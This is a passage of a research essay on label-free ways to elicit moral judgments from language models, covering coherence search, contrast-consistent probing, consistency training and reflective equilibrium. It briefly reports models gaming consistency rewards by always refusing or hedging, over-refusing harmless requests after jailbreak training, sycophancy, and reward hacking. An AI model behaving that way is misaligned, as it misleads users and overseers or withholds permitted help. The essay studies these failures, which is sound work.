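Reports can be independent even when their contents are related. In an example from Olsson, Helen says that Robert has a gun and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. Peter's statement makes Helen's more likely, since criminals often have guns. The two witnesses are still independent if each responds only to the fact being reported. In that case, once we know whether Robert has a gun, Peter's statement no longer helps us predict what Helen will say.

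A model's verdicts on the landlord and the waiter would be independent in this sense if each depended only on whether that act was wrong. But both come from the same network and training text. If the model has learned that people may keep whatever they receive by mistake, it will excuse both men whether or not that principle is right. The agreement between the verdicts is then evidence that the model has a principle, but much weaker evidence that the principle is correct.

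Asking the same question many times doesn't solve this. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time on 60% of questions, and 10% of the time on the other 40%. A single answer is right 58% of the time. If ten independent witnesses with that reliability agreed on a claim, it would be 96% likely to be true. But when ten answers from this model agree, they are right only 60% of the time, because their agreement mostly reflects the model's tendency on that question. Bovens and Hartmann likewise point out that sources acting in unison are no better than a single source.

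Optimizing for coherence makes the dependence worse, because the search picks labels to fit one another. Lewis, as Olsson quotes him, thought it absurd that unreliable reporters could serve the truth if they "fudged their stories into agreement". Agreement can be evidence of truth only if it existed before the search, because any agreement the search produces just shows that the search worked. If ICM's labels are accurate, the explanation must lie in the model's original probabilities, which it learned from the training text.

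The people who wrote that text aren't independent either. A moral opinion that appears on a million pages may come from a few religious or legal texts that everyone else repeated. A pretrained model learns from each repetition that the opinion is common, though a careful judge of testimony would discount the copies. Using several models helps only as far as they learned from different sources. The five models in Madur's test may have agreed so often partly because they were trained on much of the same text.

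Olsson notes that a little influence between witnesses weakens the effect of their agreement without cancelling it, so a developer can still gain something by making a model's verdicts less dependent on each other. The model could judge the landlord's case in separate conversations, once from a general principle and once by comparison with other cases, without seeing its earlier answers. Agreement between the two methods would be stronger evidence than agreement among ten repetitions of one of them.

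The developer would still have to know that each route is right more often than not. Easy cases with an answer key can provide some evidence of this, but a model that does well on them may do worse on contested ones. Someone who trained a model only on European writing from 1700 might find it reliable about theft and promises, and conclude they could trust it about slavery and the rights of women. Many of the writers made the same mistakes on those subjects, so the more often the model's answers agreed with each other, the more confident the developer would become in the wrong answer.

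## When the most coherent labels track the wrong concept

Even if a model has learned a good deal about right and wrong, a label-free method may find a different concept. Suppose a developer searches for coherent labels on 1,000 everyday acts and gets two groups, one full of thefts and assaults and the other full of gifts and favours. The labels may separate wrong acts from permissible ones, but they may equally separate illegal acts from legal ones, or acts people condemn from acts they accept. A model can infer the labels from one another in all three cases, so their coherence doesn't show which distinction the method found.

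The answer depends largely on salience, which is how prominent a concept is in a model's representation of a set of examples. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, make this precise for contrast-consistent search. For them, a concept is salient if the model's activations vary a lot along the direction that represents it. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question along some direction, after subtracting the averages. The variance of the gap between them is

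$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=E(X^2)+E(Y^2)-2E(XY)$$

The two squared terms are large when the positions lie far from zero, which lets a probe give confident answers. The last term adds to the variance when the two versions lie on opposite sides of zero, which lets the probe give consistent answers. Contrast-consistent search rewards confidence and consistency, so it favours directions with high variance, whatever they represent. If the pairs sit at 3 and −3 along one direction and at 1 and −1 along another, the variances are 36 and 4, and training will tend to find the first direction.

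### A constraint that every concept satisfies

A probe and its inversion can have the same loss, as we saw. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved something much more general. Take any yes/no property of the questions and write $h(q)=1$ if question $q$ has it and 0 if it doesn't. The property could be "the act is illegal" or "the question contains an even number of letters". Now consider a probe that gives $p(x^+)=h(q)$ and $p(x^-)=1-h(q)$. The two parts of its loss are

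$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2=0$$

The first is zero because the terms cancel, and the second is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero, so no probe can do better. With 1,000 questions there are $2^{1000}$ ways to divide them, and each one has a probe with a perfect score.

Their second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. Anyone can take such a probe and reverse its answers on whichever questions they like without changing the loss, provided that the loss treats confident "yes" and "no" answers alike. (The original version didn't quite do so.)

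These theorems show that a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found the truth. They don't show which probe will result from training, or even that a simple probe can express every division of the data. Farquhar and colleagues say that the result depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and that nobody has a principled argument that these will favour a probe that detects knowledge.

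In one experiment, researchers gave Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, a set of film reviews and added a sentence to each saying that Alice thought it was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copied. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods then predicted her opinion very well but did badly at predicting whether the review was positive. A probe trained on sentiment labels still worked, so the activations did contain the review's sentiment, but it was less prominent than Alice's opinion.

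Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than representing Alice's beliefs. The effect also seems to vary between models. Laurito and colleagues found it was weaker when they repeated the experiment on newer models, and with Mistral 7B only a few probes followed Alice. As a fix, they proposed sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average from the activations in it. When the distraction was a random word at the end of each review, this raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 53% to 77%.

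Moral data could easily contain a similar distraction. People who describe a dilemma online often add that their sister was furious or that their friends took their side, and a method could learn to label those opinions instead of whether the person acted wrongly.

Burns suggested that only a few concepts would pass such tests, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Such beliefs tend to be consistent, so adding more consistency checks may not exclude them. For example, a model that can predict what a Victorian clergyman would say about any case has a complete set of moral verdicts, and they will pass most of the checks that correct verdicts would pass.

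### A preference for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer to Farquhar and colleagues, and it deals with arbitrary divisions. Suppose the labels on 1,000 cases follow the number of letters in each question, and the model doesn't detect the pattern. It then gives each label a probability of about 0.5 based on the others, so the mutual predictability score is about $1000\times\log 0.5=-693$, far worse than for any labelling the model can detect. But illegality and the views of a political party are easy for the model to detect, so mutual predictability doesn't rule out labels that follow them.

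It can also rule out the intended concept. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues imagined someone who loves poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. They then ran internal coherence maximization with Llama 70B, telling the model only to judge which poem was better. The resulting labels were no more accurate than random guesses.

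Wen and colleagues designed the task to be impossible, and nobody could guess such a preference from the instructions. But the model surely knows the word "sun", and labels based on it would presumably be easy to predict from one another. So a simple, coherent and correct labelling existed, but the search didn't find it because the model doesn't connect the sun with a poem's quality.

The same could happen with a moral consideration that people rarely write about. If insect suffering matters a great deal, a method that starts from what the model associates with "wrong" will probably miss it.

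### Three stress tests

Most successes of label-free methods come from convenient datasets. Canavan and colleagues point out that in these datasets no concept is more salient than the truth, about half the examples are true, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lack one of these features.

| Difficulty | Dataset | What the method should find |
|---|---|---|
| A more salient concept | School mathematics with a professor's opinion, odd punctuation or an unusual tense added | The correct solution |
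| | LIAR: political statements from a fact-checking website | Whether the statement is true |
| | Civil Comments: comments from a news site | Whether the comment is sexually explicit |
| Few or no examples of one kind | School mathematics with 0–100% correct solutions | The correct solutions |
| | Ctrl-Z: sequences of ten computer commands | The malicious sequences |
| Questions without an agreed answer | School mathematics mixed with political claims | High confidence on the mathematics only |

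The researchers tested bootstrapping, contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis, which uses the direction of greatest variance. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a probe on labelled examples of an easy task (comparing numbers) in the hope that it will work on a harder one. Instead of running internal coherence maximization, they used bootstrapping, which takes less compute.

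In the first mathematics test, the model had to choose between two solutions, and the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of them, picked at random. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. It changed by less than 5 points when one solution had added exclamation marks and other punctuation, and by less than 2 when one solution was in a different tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it is the most salient of the three.

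The other two tests of salience, which had no artificial distraction, show that clear instructions are not enough to make a method find the right concept. When the prompt for LIAR was about whether a statement was politically left-wing, every method produced labels that mostly followed political leaning. When the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method still produced labels closer to political leaning than to the facts. On Civil Comments, where the prompt was about whether a comment was sexually explicit, the labels from every existing method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

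The effect of unbalanced data was less predictable. Contrast-consistent search did at least as well as on a balanced set when every solution in the mathematics training set was wrong, but much worse when every solution was correct. Results for computer commands were poor. Canavan and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, the only method to score above 75% was easy-to-hard generalization, which doesn't use those examples. It scored 87% with Llama 70B and 67% with Llama 8B.

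Moral data would probably be unbalanced too, because most everyday acts are permissible. To balance it, a developer would first have to know which acts are wrong.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The hybrid method trains a single probe both to achieve a low loss on the unlabelled hard questions and to answer the labelled easy ones correctly. They hoped the hard questions would bring out the salient concepts and the easy ones would exclude concepts unrelated to truth. The ensemble method combines 128 or 256 directions, in the hope that at least one represents the right concept. It weights each direction either by its agreement with the others or by its accuracy on the easy questions.

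Both remedies helped in some cases. Only ensembles based on principal component analysis avoided following political leaning on LIAR, but they still followed toxicity on Civil Comments. No method did well on all three difficulties. The clustering method of Laurito and colleagues made little difference on the problems with a professor's opinion.

### Arithmetic and politics

The test that mixed mathematics with politics matters most for moral judgment. Every method was about as confident on the political claims as on the mathematical ones. To build the test, Canavan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to turn liberal and conservative statements into questions and answers. For example, one question was how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and one answer was that it should recognize this right as fundamental to personal liberty. They kept only claims that nobody could objectively mark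 as correct or incorrect.

A confident method gives very high or very low scores, so they compared confidence with the following ratio, where $V_G$ and $V_P$ are the variances of the scores for mathematics and politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages:

$$\frac{\tfrac12 V_G}{\tfrac12 V_G+\tfrac12 V_P+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

Suppose half of the mathematics scores are 4 and half are −4. The ratio is 100%, the ideal, if every political claim scores 0, and 50% if the political scores are also split evenly between 4 and −4. Every method that didn't use labels from the mixed dataset had a ratio below 60%, including methods that did well on the mathematics. If the two sets of scores have the same average, a ratio below 60% means the political scores were at least 82% as spread out as the mathematics scores.

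Some methods failed because they found a different concept. Contrast-consistent search mainly separated mathematics from politics. Bootstrapping did well on the mathematics but treated the political claims as ordinary facts. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that it classified all the liberal answers as correct. A probe trained with labels, and with a target probability of 0.5 for political claims, did much better. So the activations contain enough information to treat the two kinds of claim differently, but the label-free methods didn't use it to do so.

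Even if the liberal answers are all correct, bootstrapping didn't provide any evidence for them. It amplified a leaning the model already had, and would presumably have made the model just as confident in conservative answers if it had leaned the other way. A moral realist might still object to calling these questions impossible, since some of the political claims may be true.

This is a problem for any method that resolves conflicts by changing the verdict the model is least sure of, because here confidence didn't even separate contested values from arithmetic. The authors admit that mixing arithmetic with political claims is artificial, and that methods might behave differently on a dataset of easy and contested moral cases. They also didn't test methods that train the whole model on its own labels.

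### Concepts that could pass for "wrong"

In most everyday cases, wrongness goes together with illegality, harm and disapproval. Theft is wrong, illegal, harmful and disapproved of, while helping a neighbour move house is none of these. A method that had learned any of these concepts would label both cases correctly. If illegality and wrongness differ on only 50 of 1,000 cases, a method that had learned illegality would still label 95% of them correctly.

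To tell the concepts apart, a developer needs cases in which they diverge but the moral verdict is still fairly uncontroversial:

| Case | People around them disapprove | Illegal | Harmful | Usual verdict today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A black woman and a white man marry in Alabama in the 1950s | yes | yes | no | permissible |
| Someone reads a housemate's diary, and the housemate never finds out | yes | no | no | wrong |
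| A whole class agrees to ignore a lonely new pupil | no | no | yes | wrong |
| A baker opens a better shop, and an older bakery has to close | no | no | yes | permissible |

Labelling by illegality gets one of these four cases right, labelling by harm gets two, and labelling by local disapproval also gets two. No combination of these properties gets all four right, because the pupil and the baker have the same entries in the middle three columns but different verdicts.

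Political slant needs a different test. The developer could write two cases, one where a treasurer steals from a refugee charity and one where a treasurer steals from a gun club, and check that the verdicts match. The results on LIAR are one reason to worry about slant in moral data. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* gives another, reporting that pushing a model's activations along moral directions also shifts its answers about political ideology.

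The hardest possibility to rule out is that the labels track what most people disapprove of today instead of what is wrong. The two differ only where most people are mistaken, and in those cases most people will also reject the answers the developer treats as correct.

A method might also find a concept broader than wrongness. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote 227 pairs of short phrases in which one version was better than the other. Some pairs differed morally, others in prudence, manners, taste or quality of evidence, and others only in how good a thing was. In each of 14 models, they selected ten attention heads (components that carry information between words) that strongly affect moral answers. Removing these heads reduced the models' preference for the better version about as much in pairs about other norms (by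 a median of 28%) as in moral pairs (23%).

The models represent the difference. When asked what each phrase was "a matter of", they picked the same standard as human annotators 81–92% of the time. But this information had little effect on the verdicts. In seven of the eight models tested, removing or exchanging the direction that carries the information weakened the preference in moral pairs by only 2–11%.

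Results from Liga and colleagues suggest that "good or bad" is more prominent in these models than "morally right or wrong". If a dataset mixes wrongdoing with foolishness and bad manners, a label-free method might therefore group them all together, though the researchers didn't test such methods. They also found that internal features that had looked moral responded mostly to the word "morally", even in a phrase about a harvest after steady rain.

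### Would morality be more salient in stronger models?

A defender of these methods can reply that the models in these experiments were fairly weak, and that a stronger model may have a clearer concept of wrongness. Wen and colleagues provide some support: they found that internal coherence maximization fell moderately short of golden labels on TruthfulQA with Llama 8B but matched them with Llama 70B. However, that result is about truth rather than wrongness, and the flaw in the consistency rule for TruthfulQA may have contributed to it. The improvement from 67% to 87% on computer commands also suggests that concepts learned from easy labels transfer better in larger models.

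The evidence about morality itself is mixed. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six kinds of moral concern and compared their directions. The average similarity was 0.26 (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated), compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. So the moral directions have something in common, which a label-free method might find. But this structure appeared early in pretraining and was about the same in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Reblitz-Richardson also warns that the shared part could be emotional charge rather than morality.

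Other measurements don't rise steadily with model size either. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* measured how well pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters separate moral violations from breaches of social norms. Qwen2.5 7B, one of the smallest, separated them most strongly. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tried to reconstruct people's moral categorizations from models' activations with a linear formula. Even in the best model, the formula explained only 26% of the variation. Care and harm was the easiest category to recover, at 34%, which fits the worry that a method could mistake harm for wrongness.

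None of these experiments used models nearly as capable as today's best, so the reply could still be right. But a clearer concept of wrongness would not be enough, because a stronger model will probably also have clearer concepts of the law, public opinion and each party's platform. A label-free method will find wrongness only if that concept is more salient in the dataset than all the others. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that simple label-free methods may fail even with very powerful models when some human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong.

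Developers could test the reply by running the same method on models of several sizes, using cases like the baker and the diary. If the defender is right, larger models should produce labels that follow the moral verdict more often when law, harm and local opinion point the other way.

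## What happens when models are trained for moral consistency

A developer can train a model directly to give the same answer to every version of a question, instead of searching for coherent labels. Several groups have done this for factual questions. The closest experiment on moral questions rewarded the model for the quality of its arguments, and its verdicts became more consistent as a by-product.

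### From a check to a reward

Most consistency rewards work roughly like this:

1. Write several versions of each case, such as six wordings of the landlord's.
2. Have the model answer each version several times.
3. Score each answer by how well it agrees with the answers to the other versions.
4. Update the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, and repeat.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) applies this to models that look up documents before answering factual questions. With $n$ wordings and $g$ answers to each, the reward for answer $j$ to wording $i$ is

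$$r_{ij}=\frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u\neq i}\sum_{m=1}^{g}\text{sim}(o_{ij},o_{um})$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the answer and "sim" measures how similar two answers are. For moral verdicts, it could be 1 if the verdicts match and 0 if they don't. Suppose a model judges the landlord four times under each of three wordings, and answers "wrong" four times under the first, three times under the second and once under the third. Under the third wording, "wrong" then earns 7/8 and "permissible" earns 1/8, so training pushes the model toward "wrong". This is a majority vote again, but across wordings instead of repeated answers to one question.

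The researchers compared answers by counting shared words and phrases, because training needs hundreds of comparisons per step and this method takes little compute. It would be a poor way to compare moral verdicts. On the single-word version of their measure, the contradictory verdicts "Keeping the money was wrong" and "Keeping the money was not wrong" score about 0.8 out of 1, while "Keeping the money was wrong" and "He should have given it back", which agree, score 0.

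Rewarding agreement alone sometimes improved accuracy on factual questions. A small model got 51.5% of trivia questions exactly right after this training, up from 42.0% before. On open-ended questions, a larger model's accuracy rose from 74% to 78% on one dataset but fell from 61% to 59% on another. The researchers suggest that correct answers tend to recur across wordings while invented ones vary. This should help less when there are only two possible verdicts, because wrong answers are then more likely to match.

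The method also had outside help on short questions, where the researchers gave the right answer to the model that wrote the paraphrases. A contested moral case has no such answer to provide. Without the answer, the paraphrases sometimes changed the question, for instance by asking about a person's ethnic background instead of their nationality. On one dataset, accuracy was 27.4% on paraphrases written without the answer and 36.4% on those written with it.

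### Agreement without judgment

A model can earn a high reward for agreement without judging any of the cases:

| Shortcut | Why it earns the reward | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "wrong" | Every version gets the same verdict | Add clear cases in which the act is permissible |
| Always say that it depends | The hedges agree with one another | Require a choice, or count hedges on clear cases |
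| Always refuse to answer | Refusals resemble one another | Check that the model still answers ordinary questions |

Designers also penalize the model for drifting from its original version, as in the formula for verifiable rewards in the first section. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* set the weight of this penalty, $\beta$, to 0.05 when the reward included no right answers.

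Suppose we subtract such a penalty from the reward for agreement. If the original model answers "wrong" 99% of the time, two of its answers already agree 98% of the time. Switching to a constant "permissible" would gain only 0.02 in agreement and cost $0.05\times\ln 100\approx 0.23$. But if the original model is evenly split, two answers agree half the time. Settling on either verdict would gain 0.5 and cost only $0.05\times\ln 2\approx 0.03$. The penalty therefore protects clear verdicts but does little to stop a toss-up from hardening into certainty. (The published algorithm rescales its rewards, so the exact balance would differ.)

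The researchers recommend watching for signs of collapse: answers share more words but agree less in content, accuracy falls, and answers get shorter. They also advise choosing $\beta$ by measuring accuracy on separate questions, which again requires some way to tell which answers are right.

Shortcuts like these can be hard to spot. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B". One of the trained models answered D on 54% of multiple-choice questions that contained no hint. This made it look resistant to hints, because a model that answers D regardless of the hint will rarely follow a hint toward another letter. By a stricter count, training removed only 18% of its hint-following when the hint came just after the options, and 10% when the hint came at the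 end of the prompt.

### Dilemmas from four novels

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, started from the idea that a model that argues well will also judge well. They trained Gemma 4 4B, a small model, in five steps:

1. A larger model extracted 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. It wrote each one in logical notation as a premise $P$ and two duties, $D_1$ and $D_2$.
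2. A logic solver kept a dilemma only if $P$ was compatible with each duty separately but not with both together. This left 156.
3. The researchers paired each dilemma with five ethical outlooks, including Kantian and utilitarian ethics, which made 780 prompts. The small model wrote eight answers to each prompt, arguing from the assigned outlook.
4. The same model then judged which answer in each pair was better argued. With 28 pairs in both orders, this took 56 judgments per prompt. When its preference changed with the order, the researchers scored the pair as a tie.
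5. They turned the wins and ties into a strength score for each answer, subtracted a penalty for length, and trained the model to favor the stronger answers.

The solver's job was to remove dilemmas with an easy compromise, which the model could otherwise exploit. For example, if a man can feed a starving child only by stealing bread, he can't both feed the child and obey the law. But the solver checks the notation and not the story, and the notation can't express that one duty outweighs the other. (The sample dilemma in the researchers' own instructions would fail the test, because its premise already states that the man stole the bread.)

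The strength scores come from a formula that allows for ties. If answers $i$ and $j$ have strengths $s_i$ and $s_j$, the probability that $i$ wins is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\nu e^{s_j}}, \qquad \nu>1$$

With $\nu=2$, two equally strong answers each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time.

This procedure did not reward consistent moral verdicts. If a verdict flipped when the two arguments swapped order, it counted as a tie. This kept the order from deciding which argument won, but the model got no reward for avoiding ties.

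### More decisive but no less sycophantic

The table shows how the model did before and after training, and how the untrained model did with four worked examples in its prompt. These examples were chosen either at random or to demonstrate the desired behavior.

| | Untrained | Trained | Four random examples | Four chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places (ambiguous scenarios) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
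| Sides with whoever tells the story (moral sycophancy) | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Clear scenarios it calls irresolvable, out of 587 | 5 | 3 | 103 | 32 |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

Training more than halved the flips. The model also recognized ambiguity slightly more often than before (19.1% against 16.0%), so the reduction did not come from teaching it to deny that a scenario was ambiguous. But moral sycophancy barely changed, and the model accepted users' framing more often. The 3.1-point fall on fables has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.8 points.

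De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues treat sycophancy as a failure of validity, but it is also a failure of consistency. The test presents the same quarrel from each side. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which uses a similar test with 1,591 pairs of posts, counts how often a model tells both parties that they are not at fault. Occasionally that is true, but in most quarrels the two verdicts conflict. So the training made verdicts more stable when the options changed places and no more stable when the narrator changed. (A model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score on this test, which is another shortcut.)

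The figures for framing depend heavily on which model rates the replies. The table uses the evaluated model's own ratings. A larger model that took no part in the training rated 54.3% of the untrained model's replies as accepting the user's framing, compared with 58.6% of the trained model's. Both sets of ratings show an increase, but we can't trust the absolute rates from either.

One explanation is that the model learned to sound decisive. The reward favored words such as "must" and "should", which became more common, while "because" and "although" became rarer. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will use the most readily available premise, the one the user supplied. Decisiveness could also explain why the model flipped less often. As Huang's curve showed, the form of a question matters most when a model's preference is weak, so a model with stronger preferences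 will flip less even if those preferences are no better.

The consistency also didn't carry over to the model's other role, judging pairs of arguments written by people. Swapping the order of the arguments reversed its preference in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% afterwards.

Flips are easy to reduce by putting examples in the prompt. Four random examples reduced them more than training did, but the model then called 103 of the 587 clear scenarios irresolvable, which looks like the hedging shortcut. The chosen examples lowered sycophancy but also made the model accept the user's framing much more often.

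Two further training runs tested whether design choices mattered. The main run had trained only the model's visible answers, so one variant also trained its private reasoning. Its flip rate was within a point of the main run's. It regained 2.1 of the 3.1 points lost on fables, but was 3.7 points more sycophantic and accepted the user's framing 5.8 points more often. The other variant used computer-generated dilemmas instead of the novels. Its flip rate was also within about a point of the main run's, so the novels don't explain the gain in consistency, but its sycophancy was 4.6 points higher.

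The researchers trained one small model, once per configuration, so their confidence intervals don't account for variation between training runs. They didn't train against a separate, fixed judge, so they can't tell whether the effects come from self-judgment or from rewarding argument quality in general. No humans rated the trained model's arguments. All the literary dilemmas come from nineteenth-century Western novels.

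### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Another Google DeepMind group, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), trained models directly for invariance in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They paired each clean question with a wrapped version that added misleading text, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. They compared two methods. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) records the model's answer to the clean question and trains it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model so that its activations on the wrapped question resemble those on the clean one.

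On multiple-choice questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 3 27B resisted the suggestion 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT. Its accuracy on questions without a suggested answer rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted 86.0% of the time before training, 89.2% after BCT and 86.7% after ACT, but its accuracy fell by one to three points.

The researchers also trained models to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model do something it would normally refuse. BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test. But Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that were worded to look harmful, down from 98.1% to 73.1%. This is a partial version of the refusal shortcut. The researchers had left out the data that developers normally add to prevent it, and they expect that including this data would help.

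For a moral question, the clean version might describe what a landlord did, and the wrapped version might add "I'm the landlord, and I think I was entitled to it." BCT would train the model to give the wrapped version the same verdict it gave the clean one. This seems more likely to reduce moral sycophancy than rewarding good arguments would. A group-similarity reward would instead favor the most common verdict across the wrapped versions, so if most of them came from landlords, the model could learn to side with landlords. But BCT needs a clean version, and many disputes are described to a model by only one party.

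BCT would also train the model to repeat any mistake in the clean verdict. Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, and in their jailbreak experiments they kept only prompts that the model had originally refused. Doing the same for moral judgment would mean keeping only cases where the clean verdict is right, which requires labels.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied consistency training to models they had first made sycophantic, so that the models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. ACT increased sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points. BCT increased it by 10.0 points, but its effect varied so much between runs that the direction could be due to chance. They say their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because their own models were often already sycophantic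 on the clean prompts.

The same methods cut reward hacking, in which a model games a test instead of doing the task, by 55.2 points (ACT) and 48.5 points (BCT). Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to strengthen stable habits and remove erratic ones. In support, they found that two models' answers to identical prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. They don't yet have a complete causal explanation, and some effects reversed in larger models. If the pattern holds for moral verdicts, training would remove scattered mistakes but preserve or strengthen a bias that appears in every version of a case, such as a preference for doing nothing.

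### Hints and reasons

Users' remarks can also point to the correct answer. Gupta and colleagues compared BCT, ACT and two related methods, and found that training reduced the influence of these correct hints about as much as that of incorrect ones. They then used an answer key to adjust BCT's training targets so that the model would still learn to follow correct hints. This mostly weakened BCT's effect on both kinds of hints and didn't make the model more selective.

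This matters for moral advice because a user's remark may contain a reason. "I think the landlord was right" gives the model little evidence, but "the tenant told him to keep it" adds a fact that changes the case. A model trained to ignore the first remark might also learn to discount the second. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, since its hints contained no evidence. It also involved only two small models answering multiple-choice questions.

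The position of the hint also mattered. In training, hints always came before the question. When hints came at the end of the prompt in testing, ACT and a method that works on the model's attention each removed less than a tenth of the hint-following. People who describe a quarrel often give their own opinion last, so a developer would need to train with opinions in several positions. When Gupta and colleagues did this with BCT, it also reduced hint-following when the hint came at the end, but in one of the two models it then worked only half as well for hints at the start.

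### The missing experiment

None of these experiments rewards a model for agreement between its moral verdicts and then checks whether it resolved conflicts between them correctly. Alizadeh and colleagues came close when they trained models on coherent moral labels, but their method rewarded labels that predict one another rather than verdicts that stay the same when a question is reworded. *MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on moral verdicts in 680 ambiguous scenarios, but it rewards decisions that match an assigned ethical framework. Its results show whether a model can learn a given framework, but not which verdicts a model would reach if it were trained for consistency alone.

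The quantity to measure is the share of conflicts that the model resolves correctly, $q$. If a share $F$ of pairs flip before training, and training removes all the flips and leaves the other verdicts alone, accuracy changes by

$$F\left(q-\tfrac12\right)$$

When $q$ is 50%, the model becomes perfectly consistent and no more accurate.

Existing moral datasets are badly suited to measuring $q$. In the experiment with the novels, most of the untrained model's flips were on the ambiguous scenarios, which have no answer key. It flipped on only 1.2% of the clear ones, so resolving every conflict correctly would raise accuracy by 0.6 points. Distinguishing a $q$ of 60% from 50% takes roughly 200 resolved conflicts, and at that flip rate the developer would need about 16,000 clear scenarios. The developer could measure $q$ more easily by using scenarios where nearly everyone agrees on the verdict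 and making changes that cause more flips, such as adding the user's opinion or retelling the story from the other side.

The experiment would also need a control group trained on its own answers without a reward for agreement. In one of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, this kind of training produced two-thirds of BCT's effect on the hints that BCT trains models to resist. Finally, some pairs should differ in a detail that ought to change the verdict, such as the tenant telling the landlord to keep the money, because a model that has only learned to repeat itself would get those pairs wrong.

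## Whether different starting points reach the same equilibrium

When a model removes every conflict among its moral verdicts, its final view may still depend on the verdicts it began with. If models with very different starting verdicts consistently reached the same view, something other than those verdicts would have to explain the agreement. If their final views differed, a moral realist would say that at most one was entirely correct. Since the 1970s, philosophers have debated whether people would converge in this way, mostly in objections to reflective equilibrium.

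### Judgments, principles and mutual adjustment

Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955 as a way to justify rules of logic. People change a rule when it allows conclusions they can't accept, and they give up a conclusion when it breaks a rule they want to keep. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium.

Rawls starts from considered judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, these are judgments that people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. (A developer could filter a model's verdicts similarly by dropping those that change with the wording or with the user's opinion.) Rawls then looks for principles that explain the judgments and extend them to new cases. When a principle and a judgment conflict, either can be revised. Rawls treated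 even firm convictions, such as opposition to religious intolerance, as provisionally fixed.

Rawls also proposed discarding judgments that people make hesitantly, but this can remove the judgments most likely to change a person's mind. For example, someone with far-right convictions might have faint, uncertain intuitions in favor of equality, which the filter would discard. A developer who keeps only a model's most confident verdicts takes the same risk.

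In narrow reflective equilibrium, people fit principles to their initial judgments and make only minor corrections. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories from fields such as psychology. These theories need some independent support, since a theory someone believes only because it fits their moral judgments can't add support to those judgments. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider everything the wide version requires.

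### Same judgments, different principles

Ana and Ben are thinking about two cases. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the second, a surgeon can save five patients by killing a healthy sixth and transplanting the organs. Ana and Ben agree on three judgments but hold them with different confidence:

| Judgment | Ana | Ben |
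|---|---|---|
| The bystander may divert the trolley | 70% | 95% |
| The surgeon may not kill the patient | 99% | 99% |
| The two cases don't differ in any way that matters | 90% | 65% |

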